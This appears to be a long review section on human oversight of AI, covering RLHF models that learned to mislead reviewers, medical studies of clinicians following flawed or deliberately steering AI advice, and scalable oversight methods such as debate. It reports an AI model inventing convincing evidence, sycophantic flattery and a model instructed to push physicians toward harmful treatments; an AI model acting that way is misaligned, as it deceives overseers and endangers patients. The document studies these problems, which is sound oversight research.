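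In a trial of novices doing practical laboratory tasks, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) found that those who used language models more did not perform better. They may have been unable to recognise incorrect or incomplete replies, and may not have known what to ask next. But people who were struggling may also have asked for more help, as with the longer chats on MMLU.

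### Training on human approval

Training a model on human approval may leave it with the mistakes that reviewers miss, and researchers have tried to measure how much harder those mistakes are to catch. This training usually takes the form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers, a second program learns to predict their judgements, and the developer trains the model to score well with that program. The second program will probably miss the same mistakes as the reviewers.

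*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two small models. One answered two-option questions about stories from the QuALITY dataset and argued for its answer. The other wrote short programs. For the reading questions, the researchers tried two automatic graders, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on users' general preferences between chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because human reviewers in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few of their own simple tests.

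Human reviewers then judged answers from before and after the training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five people had three minutes for each reading question and could consult the story. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it. These students were not laypeople, but the time limit put them in a similar position. In all three tests, reviewers accepted a larger share of the wrong answers after the training.

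| | False acceptance rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, grader trained on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, grader trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The increase was 24.1 points on reading questions with the first grader and 18.3 points on programming. Reviewers also approved more answers overall, by 6 to 14 points, although the models had barely improved at the tasks. With the first grader, reviewers misjudged 58.5% of the reading answers after training, more than they would have by guessing at random.

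The errors were harder to see after training. Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, it defended the same option throughout and invented more convincing evidence for it. The programs had become more tangled, so reviewers stopped trying to follow the code and relied on their own tests, which many wrong programs passed. The reviewers weren't rushing, as they spent slightly longer on each program than before (558 seconds compared with 540).

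Other researchers have since found serious problems with the training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the reading model had seen only the beginning of each story. In about 86–88% of cases, that part didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The automatic graders hadn't seen the stories at all, so they couldn't have rewarded the model for being right. The model could hardly learn to answer correctly under these conditions, and persuasion was the main thing left for it to learn.

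Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general-preference grader. This time they used a newer model, had it reason before answering, and gave both it and the grader the full story. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had produced no improvement. When they kept the newer model but again withheld the story from the grader and gave the model only a short piece of it, accuracy stayed close to guessing, so most of the improvement came from providing the full story. They didn't rerun the programming experiment. The training in that experiment had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

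The original team defended its setup in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They said that training software commonly cuts off long texts, and that withholding the story imitated real reviewers, who don't have time to read long documents. That is true of some reviewers, but the 2024 paper had presented the training as standard practice without mentioning the missing text. A developer who noticed that a model couldn't see the material it was answering questions about would normally fix that. The human results still show that reviewers accept more wrong answers from a model that has learned to persuade, but they are much weaker evidence that ordinary training produces such a model.

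Other evidence also suggests that training on approval can make answers worse. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites earlier research in which human raters tended to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs, and notes that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but the model also made more unverified claims and more often used true statements to give a false impression. However, flattery and vague language are not necessarily hard to notice, and OpenAI's users noticed the flattery.

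Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the experiment. Their corrected model makes fewer errors than the original, but nobody has measured whether reviewers would catch a larger or smaller share of the remaining errors.

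## Can experts catch an AI's mistakes in their own field?

A layperson may accept a wrong answer about surgery because they don't know enough to reject it. Surgeons usually know enough, so experiments on experts show how much expertise helps people catch an AI's mistakes. Most of these experiments come from medicine, where researchers can take cases with an established diagnosis, give doctors AI advice that contains known errors, and count how often the doctors follow it.

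### Planted errors

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. In an online survey, these clinicians read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays and laboratory results. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. They did two cases alone and six with an AI model's predictions. In three of those six, the researchers used a model they had trained to be biased. One such model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

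Working alone, the clinicians got 73% of these judgements right. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, to about 62%. The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, reports that accuracy fell mainly because clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patients didn't have (lower specificity).

Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that the model had relied on. The biased models' heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, which the researchers had expected to reveal the bias. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points among clinicians who saw heatmaps, and the small improvement over the group without them could be due to chance. Heatmaps seem to add little even when the AI is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*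 describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's predictions. Adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

Doctors who had studied the weaknesses of language models also followed wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) reports an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's suggestions and conventional medical references. Half of the physicians had access to accurate suggestions for all six cases, while for the other half the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three cases.

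Three other doctors, who didn't know which group was which, graded the physicians' reasoning. The group with accurate advice scored 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. If the whole difference came from the three cases with flawed advice, the second group got about 62% of those right. That would mean physicians usually reached the right diagnosis despite bad advice, but were wrong about four times as often as with good advice. NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research, reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the AI, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

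*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the planted errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease in which the immune system disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The AI instead diagnosed amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which is usually fatal, and cited a muscle test that was not in the case. A physician could catch this error by knowing what the antibodies meant, or just by checking the case for the test.

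### Errors that show only over many cases

A system can also deteriorate after a good start, for example through a technical fault or a change in the patient population. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with 48 participants in Germany (11 experienced physicians, 19 residents and 18 final-year medical students). Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of AI recommendations. The researchers told them that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited the recommendations so that nine of the first ten were right, six of the second ten, five of the third and none of the last. They also paired each of the last ten sounds with an image of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

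Participants were correct on about 81% of the first ten recordings and 58% of the last ten. Every recommendation in the last ten was wrong, so participants accepted 42% of them. After the experiment, six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed.

Half of the participants had to classify each recording themselves before seeing the recommendation, so they had already formed a view when the wrong answer arrived. On the last ten recordings, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. Answering first showed no sign of protecting them, though with 24 people in each group, this is only weak evidence that it does harm. The accuracy of their initial answers stayed about the same throughout the experiment, but their confidence in those answers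 fell.

The participants had some evidence that the system was failing, because they must have disagreed with it more and more. Suppose a doctor classifies 75% of heart sounds correctly without help, and the doctor's errors are independent of the AI's. The doctor would disagree with the AI about three times in the first ten recordings, four or five times in the second ten, and seven or eight times in the last ten. The doctor could easily attribute the rise from three to four or five to chance. But if the AI had been 96% accurate, seven or more disagreements in ten would happen less than 1% of the time. Disagreement alone doesn't show who is wrong, though, and the loss of confidence suggests that some participants blamed themselves.

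In Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians saw the outcome of every decision and still didn't correct the AI. The researchers recruited people online who said they were doctors and asked them to treat 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label.

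The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the 30 labelled less sensitive. If the second group had received the drug as often as the first, about five more of its patients would have recovered. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, giving it 70 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct rating was 50 for both.

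In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians rated its effectiveness at 68 for patients the AI had labeled highly sensitive and 47 for the others, when both should have been zero. In the first group, they had few untreated patients for comparison, because the average physician left only six or seven of the 30 untreated. In the second group, they treated about 11 and left 19 untreated, which is a reasonable comparison, but they still thought the drug worked. The AI's labels can explain the gap between 68 and 47. The rest of the mistake probably has less to do with AI, because people often credit a treatment when most patients recover anyway.

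Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels might have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and doctors learn to follow tested classification systems unless they have a strong reason not to. That could justify the first few decisions, but the final ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing 60 outcomes, are harder to justify.

### Deliberate steering

*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) tested physicians with an AI system instructed to persuade them, rather than with planted errors or random faults. The 225 physicians, from 42 countries, all had expertise in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with severe brain and nerve conditions. They made a series of diagnosis and treatment decisions in this field, working with the same model in two conditions without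 knowing that the conditions differed. In one, the model was instructed to guide them towards options that a panel of experts had agreed were correct. In the other, it was instructed to steer them towards options the panel had agreed were harmful.

| | Helpful instructions | Harmful instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 (9%) | 190 of 225 (84%) |
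| Harmful decisions at the targeted points | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions at the targeted points | 83% | 25% |

Of the 190 physicians who made harmful decisions with the hostile version, 141 reported nothing unusual about it, and only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering. More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected.

These figures compare a hostile adviser with a helpful one, so some of the fall in correct decisions comes from losing good advice. Physicians working alone would presumably have scored in between. The cases were also anonymised records, so the physicians could not re-examine the patients. Even so, they chose the harmful option about half the time when a capable model argued for it, in a specialty they knew.

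### Errors in AI-written documents

Doctors also review text drafted by AI systems, and here the evidence includes real patients. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial at a children's emergency department. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge documents either assembled from standard templates or drafted by a language model, and analysed 117 of the cases. Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts before signing them.

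The clinicians removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements that the model had added, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that it had spelled out wrongly. Their false acceptance rate was therefore 18% for unsupported statements and 73% for wrongly expanded abbreviations. A plausible reason is that a clinician who has just seen a child will notice a symptom the child never had. A wrongly expanded abbreviation (for example, "physical examination" where the notes meant "pulmonary embolism") can read smoothly, and the draft no longer shows the original letters.

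The researchers found no discrepancy they considered seriously consequential in any of the 117 final records. Because only 58 of those records were AI-assisted, the true rate of serious errors in AI-assisted records could still be as high as about 5%. Families understood the AI-assisted records about as well as the others.

*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) reports a study in which junior clinicians did worse, detecting 15.8% of the hallucinations, or invented statements, in medical information written by GPT-4o. About one in eight detected none. The clinicians did no better when an error would have had more serious consequences. The encounters were simulated, and the study had no comparison group of senior doctors.

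### Does it matter that the advice comes from an AI?

To test whether people defer to an AI because it is an AI or would treat any adviser the same way, researchers give everyone identical advice and change only the label. In one such experiment, reported in *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), internal medicine faculty gave the advice similarly high ratings and adopted it at nearly the same rate whether they believed it came from an AI or a human specialist.

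In the largest experiment of this kind, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (*Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, 2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's work with a mark of 5 out of 10 and asked what mark it deserved. A list beside the work stated which of the five answers were correct. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, for which the fair mark was 8, while others saw work with only one, for which it was 2. The researchers told half of the teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and the other half that an AI had.

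When the 5 was too harsh, teachers corrected it less fully if they thought an AI had given it. Their own marks ended up an average of 1.6 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.4 points if they thought a colleague had given the 5. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues put the gap at 0.3 points, or 22%. When the 5 was too generous, it made no significant difference whether teachers thought it came from an AI or a colleague.

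The label affected teachers' grades less than the mark did. The 5 was three points off, and teachers kept nearly half of that error even when they believed it came from a colleague. Some of this may have been deliberate, since several teachers commented that they consider illness or a hard home life when grading. But the result suggests that much of what looks like deference to AI is a more general reluctance to overrule an existing judgement.

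Goulas and colleagues think that a harsh mark makes an AI seem competent. Their analysis of the teachers' opinions supports this only weakly, because the teachers gave those opinions after marking the work and, on average, rated the AI as less able than the human colleague. The extra deference appeared mainly among younger teachers, those with higher degrees and those confident with technology, but the differences between groups were uncertain. Years of teaching experience made no significant difference.

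### When experts reject good advice

Accurate AI advice often helps experts, as it did the neurosurgeons and Jabbour's clinicians. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 92 clinicians worked through five complex cases, and those who could use GPT-4 outperformed those with only standard references. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports that physicians changed some of their initial decisions about a patient with chest pain after reading GPT-4's advice, and their accuracy improved. Knowable Magazine cites an analysis of 43 trials in which colonoscopies, a routine procedure, found more polyps with AI assistance than without it.

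But experts can also do worse than the AI alone because they reject its correct answers. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who could use a language model with physicians who had only conventional resources. Access to the model didn't significantly improve diagnostic reasoning, although the model alone scored higher than either group. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, notes that the trial did not establish why. The physicians may have distrusted the model's answers or not known how to ask for them. Another review, *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, argues that physicians often dismiss accurate suggestions in favour of their first impressions.

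A little algebra shows when a reviewer improves on the AI's answers to yes-or-no questions. If the AI is right with probability a, and the reviewer rejects a share d of its wrong answers and a share r of its right ones, their combined accuracy is

a(1 − r) + (1 − a)d.

This is higher than a only if d/r is greater than a/(1 − a). For a reviewer who rejects half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones, d/r is 5.

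| AI alone | With this reviewer | Ratio d/r needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 74% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 86% | 9 |
| 99% | 89.6% | 99 |

The reviewer helps when the AI is less than about 83% accurate and does harm above that. To avoid doing harm with a 99% accurate AI, the reviewer would have to be at least 99 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. The requirement is stricter with more than two options, because a reviewer who correctly rejects an answer can replace it with another wrong one.

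The heart-sound experiment followed this pattern. On the first ten recordings, the AI was right 90% of the time and the participants with its help only 81%, so they must have rejected at least 9.5% of its correct recommendations. On the later recordings, when the AI was failing, they did better than it did but still trusted it too much. One would expect both errors from people who could not tell whether the AI was reliable.

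### How far the experiments apply to hospitals

In the experiments with planted errors, half of the AI-assisted cases typically contained flawed advice. A hospital would hardly keep a system that bad, so the overall losses in these studies are much larger than the losses to expect in practice. Jabbour's clinicians gained 2.9 points from the ordinary model and lost 11.3 points with the biased ones. If 5% of a system's predictions were of the biased kind and people reacted in the same way, the average effect would be

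0.95 × 2.9 − 0.05 × 11.3 ≈ +2.2 points.

The system would do net harm only if more than about 20% of its predictions were biased. This calculation is rough because the system's errors could be concentrated in particular groups, such as patients over 80, who would be worse off even if the average patient benefited.

Rare errors may also be harder to catch. Schlicker and colleagues point out that staying alert is especially hard when a system has made no mistakes so far. Three bad suggestions in an hour might make a doctor suspicious, but one a month would not. The experiments therefore probably exaggerate the overall harm from wrong advice, but may understate how often doctors miss a given error.

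The share of errors that got past experts varies widely between studies.

| Errors | Reviewers | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported additions to discharge documents | Emergency clinicians | 18% |
| Wrong classifications of heart sounds, last ten recordings | Physicians and final-year students | 42% |
| Harmful options promoted by a hostile model | Physicians working in their own specialty | 49% |
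| Wrongly expanded abbreviations in discharge documents | Emergency clinicians | 73% |
| Hallucinations in medical information | Junior clinicians | 84% |

No single percentage describes how well experts catch AI mistakes, because the kind of error can matter as much as who reviews it. The lowest and fourth-lowest figures, for example, come from the same clinicians reading the same documents.

Doctors working from written cases also can't examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague, as they could on a ward. In a simulation of intensive care, 38 specialists received AI treatment recommendations, some of them unsafe. Most of the specialists rejected the unsafe ones promptly, and many sought help from someone more senior. But hospital doctors are often tired, interrupted and short of time, while Qazi's physicians had twelve and a half minutes per case and no other work.

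*Inequity in imaging*, a statement from a subcommittee of the European Society of Radiology, cites studies in which incorrect AI output led radiologists to make wrong decisions about mammograms, lung nodules and chest X-rays. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* accepts that experts are vulnerable to such errors but concludes that existing studies don't establish how often this causes harm in routine practice. In mammography screening, AI assistance has increased detection and reduced the reading workload without an unacceptable rise in cancers that appear between screenings.

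Long-term use of AI could make experts worse at catching its mistakes. The same review describes a before-and-after study in which doctors who had got used to AI assistance during colonoscopies found fewer adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, when working without it. This is limited evidence because it comes from a single study without a randomised comparison, but none of the experiments above lasted long enough to show such an effect.

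### Missing knowledge, misplaced trust or too little effort?

Lack of knowledge explains surprisingly little of experts' failure to catch an AI's mistakes. The teachers had a list of the correct answers in front of them. In the heart-sound experiment, once the system began to fail, participants who answered before seeing its advice became less accurate after seeing it, so they abandoned correct answers they already had. Jabbour's clinicians did better on their own than with the biased models. Qazi's trial is less clear on this point because it had no group without AI, and some of the physicians might have missed the diagnosis anyway.

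This may be why experience helps so little in catching errors. Schlicker, Barrit and Goulas all looked for an effect of experience and found no clear one. Schlicker's result is weak evidence because only 11 of the participants were experienced physicians, but the other two studies were much larger. Together, they suggest that beyond a certain point, more years in the profession don't help people catch errors. They don't show that professional training is useless for this, because none of them compared trained people with untrained ones.

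Misplaced trust fits the results better, although the trust was often reasonable to begin with. Schlicker's participants had heard that the AI was 96% accurate. Consider again a doctor who is right 75% of the time and disagrees with such a system about a heart sound. If their errors are independent and normal and abnormal sounds are equally common, the odds that the AI is the one in the right are

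(0.96 × 0.25) : (0.04 × 0.75) = 8 : 1.

The doctor should defer to the system on the first disagreement. The mistake was to keep trusting the 96% figure as disagreements accumulated. Average trust in the system fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, even though the system had gone from nearly always right to always wrong. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists knowledge of the system among the conditions for effective review. This is different from medical knowledge, since a cardiologist can be an expert on heart murmurs without knowing when the software fails.

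Experts can learn about an AI by comparing its answers with their own, but only if the two are independent. Bihorac describes a trial in which 70 US physicians gave their opinions either before or after the AI gave its own. The physicians scored 82% when they went first and 85% when the AI did, a difference that could be chance. In 58 exchanges that the researchers examined more closely, an AI that had been given the physician's three diagnoses included all three in its own list 48% of the time. When the AI went first, the lists matched that closely only 3% of the time. An AI asked for a second opinion may therefore repeat the physician's diagnosis if the physician shares it first.

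Too little effort probably explains some of the misses, such as the abbreviations and the muscle test that wasn't in the case. But making people work harder hasn't reliably helped. Schlicker's participants gained nothing from having to answer first, and the junior clinicians were no more accurate when the stakes were higher. Effort can also mislead people, as it did the laypeople whose research made them surer of wrong answers.

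Telling doctors where to focus their effort may work better. In a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on how three other AI models rated the advice. That group scored 7.6 points higher (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). Because it saw both cues, the trial doesn't show how much each contributed. It also doesn't show whether a red light made physicians think harder or simply defer to the other models.

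Thorough checking takes a lot of work, even for an expert. Ashoo points out that an AI's conclusion can be wrong for the patient even when every source it cites is real and every statement about those sources is accurate. To catch this, a physician may have to read the studies, weigh them and reach a conclusion independently. Using the AI saves no work if the physician does this for every answer, but checking only some answers requires knowing which ones to check.

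## Can AI help people check AI?

An AI system could help a person check answers by picking out doubtful ones, finding evidence or pointing to mistakes in another system's work. For accuracy, this is worth doing only if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone. In most experiments where the AI outperformed the person, the two together did worse than the AI alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations. The real loss may be a little smaller, because choosing the better performer after seeing the scores favours whichever scored well by luck.

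The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI outperformed people, the combination fell 0.54 standard deviations short of the AI. One team found both patterns with the same experimental design. The AI scored 73% at identifying birds, while people scored 81% and the two together scored 90%. The AI also scored 73% at spotting fake hotel reviews, but people scored 55% and the two together scored 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That is discouraging for anyone supervising a system that knows more than they do, because they, like the people judging hotel reviews, are worse at the task than the AI.

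In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Showing the AI's explanations or confidence made no significant difference on average. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task. Their average gain was 0.22, but three experiments are too few to distinguish that from no gain.

Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. Recchia and colleagues also point out that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss in studies from 2022–23, so the problem might have been disappearing, but a later review suggests it wasn't. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, human–AI combinations did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. Combinations did better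 in experiments that divided the work between the human and the AI, though those experiments may have differed in other ways too. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some figures may be wrong, but the overall result matches the earlier review.

### Giving people the cases the AI is unsure about

Google DeepMind tested one way for people and AI to divide the work of fact-checking a chatbot's answers, a task people already do for AI companies. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini and used labels from high-quality human raters as the ground truth.

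An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict. It repeated this 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict as its answer, and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. It was right on 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited online averaged 75.1%, and a majority vote among those who rated the same sentence was right on 80.6%.

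The researchers then accepted the AI's answer whenever its confidence was above 62% and used the people's majority vote for the other 280 sentences. Accuracy rose to 89.3%. The figures below for the confident cases can be calculated from the others.

| | Sentences | AI alone | People's majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's confidence above 62% | 1,638 | 92% | 82% |
| AI's confidence 62% or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
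| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

The AI and the people both did worse on the sentences the AI was unsure about, but the AI's accuracy fell much further. Using the people's votes on those sentences gained about 30 correct verdicts, which raised accuracy on the whole set by 1.6 points.

This method works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, and even here it missed more than half of the AI's errors. About 111 of the roughly 236 errors were among the 280 sentences that went to people. Nobody reviewed the other 125, because the AI was confident in those answers. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, so the method would probably do slightly worse on new ones.

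### Evidence without a verdict

The fact-checker could also help people with the sentences it was unsure about. The researchers showed different groups of raters different parts of its output. When its verdict was right, raters who saw only its search results and selected quotations scored 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When its verdict was wrong, they scored 64.0% compared with 61.5%, so the evidence did no measurable harm.

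Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence scored 84% when it was right. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters. Showing the verdict and confidence without the reasoning had a similar effect, even though the AI's confidence on these sentences was never above 62%, which should have made raters cautious. This is probably because someone who also sees a verdict can simply agree with it, while someone who sees only a quotation has to decide what it shows, and may notice that it doesn't support the claim.

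When Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence-only version with more raters and took majority votes, the combined system reached 91.3%. Some of the gain from 89.3% may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, unaided individuals averaged 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1% at the start. By then, the search results and quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's full output made raters less accurate. The best form of help may change as reviewers gain experience.

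About three-quarters of the errors left in the 91.3% system were the AI's confident mistakes. Giving the human raters better help could not remove these errors, because the raters never saw those sentences.

### Debate

One way to expose a confident mistake is to have another AI argue against it. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a method called debate, in which two equally capable AI systems defend opposite answers and a judge who knows less than either decides between them. The researchers hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so that a system trained to win debates would learn to tell the truth.

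*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate with human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. The questions were about science fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judges had not. The judge first estimated the probability of each of two answers. Each debater defended a randomly assigned answer and wrote an opening statement without seeing the other debater's. Debaters could quote short passages from the story, which the software marked as genuine. The judge then asked questions or commented, the debaters replied in turn, and the judge revised the probabilities.

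After each round, the judge could stop or take a small penalty to continue. The judge's score was log₂ p − 0.05t, where p was the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer and t was the number of times the judge had continued. Raising that probability from 80% to 90% added 0.17 to the score, enough to justify up to three more rounds. This rule rewards judges for reporting what they believe and for stopping when they expect to learn little more.

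Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after questioning a single adviser. But when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, accuracy did not differ between the two methods. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported a better result with newer AI debaters on similar questions. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with no help. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive arguments raised accuracy in debates and lowered it with a single adviser.

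The single adviser was a weak baseline, however, because the researchers made it defend the wrong answer half the time. A judge who accepted everything it said would have been right 50% of the time. If the adviser were an ordinary system that is right on 90% of questions, the same judge would score 90%, higher than the judges in either study's debates. Michael and colleagues chose the 50% rate partly to make the two methods comparable and partly to represent the worst case, in which training has taught a system to sound truthful whether or not it is. The results are therefore evidence that debate helps when an adviser may be arguing for a falsehood, but they don't show that debate beats asking a mostly reliable adviser.

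In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) argues for letting an AI adviser choose which answer to defend, even if it might be scheming, as long as developers train it to be as convincing as possible. Khan replied that a non-expert would still struggle to tell truth from lies. An AI could give a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational, and another that it is irrational. A non-expert who saw only one argument might accept either, whereas a debate would make them compare the two.

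Both studies are also limited because they used stories hidden from the judge. A genuine quotation could settle many disputes about a story, but interpreting a ferritin level takes training that a quotation can't provide. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier studies without hidden material, judges did not consistently do better with debate than when answering on their own.

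Results with human judges and no hidden story have been positive but modest. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges' accuracy on claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after talking to a single adviser. Carro and colleagues tested human judges on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a single adviser. With only two options, the debate group started below chance, and guessing again would have brought it back to about 50%, less than eight points below its final score.

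The benefit didn't clearly carry over to related questions either. When the researchers asked about a different aspect of the same topic, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may be due to chance.

The DeepMind fact-checkers also tried a one-round debate, in which they read an AI argument for each verdict. The debate neither helped nor misled them. It was by far the longest material any group received, and they may have ignored it.

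### Letting the models settle it

In a debate, each model must defend its assigned answer even after the other gives a good reason to abandon it. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let models switch answers. Two models answer a question independently. If they disagree, each looks for the crux, the premise or step that causes the disagreement. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and explains why. They repeat this until they agree, for up to five turns. A weaker judge then reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

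The test used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which the two models disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges were small AI models rather than people.

| Method | Judges' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two advisers arguing independently | 57.0% |
| Resolving the disagreement | 62.1% |

The new method clearly beat debate, but the stronger of the two models alone was right on 64.6% of the same questions. Someone who knew which model was generally stronger could have skipped the discussion, used that model's answers, and done slightly better. The judges also checked very little. The models reached agreement on 607 of the questions, and the judges adopted the shared answer on 605 of them.

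The method therefore mostly measures how well two models can correct each other. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are trying to find the truth, so the method offers no protection against a model that isn't. It also never starts if both models give the same wrong answer, which happens often because different models share many of their mistakes.

### When each expert can rule out only one answer

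Another approach uses several human specialists, each of whom needs to know only one field. Suppose an AI chooses among four diagnoses, each from a different specialty. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with the patient but may be sure that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI's accuracy from such partial judgements.

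For each question, the researchers pick one of the specialists at random and ask whether the answer lies in that specialist's field. If the specialist says yes, they have the correct answer; otherwise, they can rule out one wrong option. We now consider only the questions where the specialist said no.

Let K be the number of options and A the AI's accuracy. If the AI is right, its answer can't be the option that the specialist ruled out. If it is wrong, it has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong options. The ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of these, so the two match with probability 1/(K − 1). The overall match rate m is therefore

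m = (1 − A) / (K − 1),

which gives

A = 1 − (K − 1)m.

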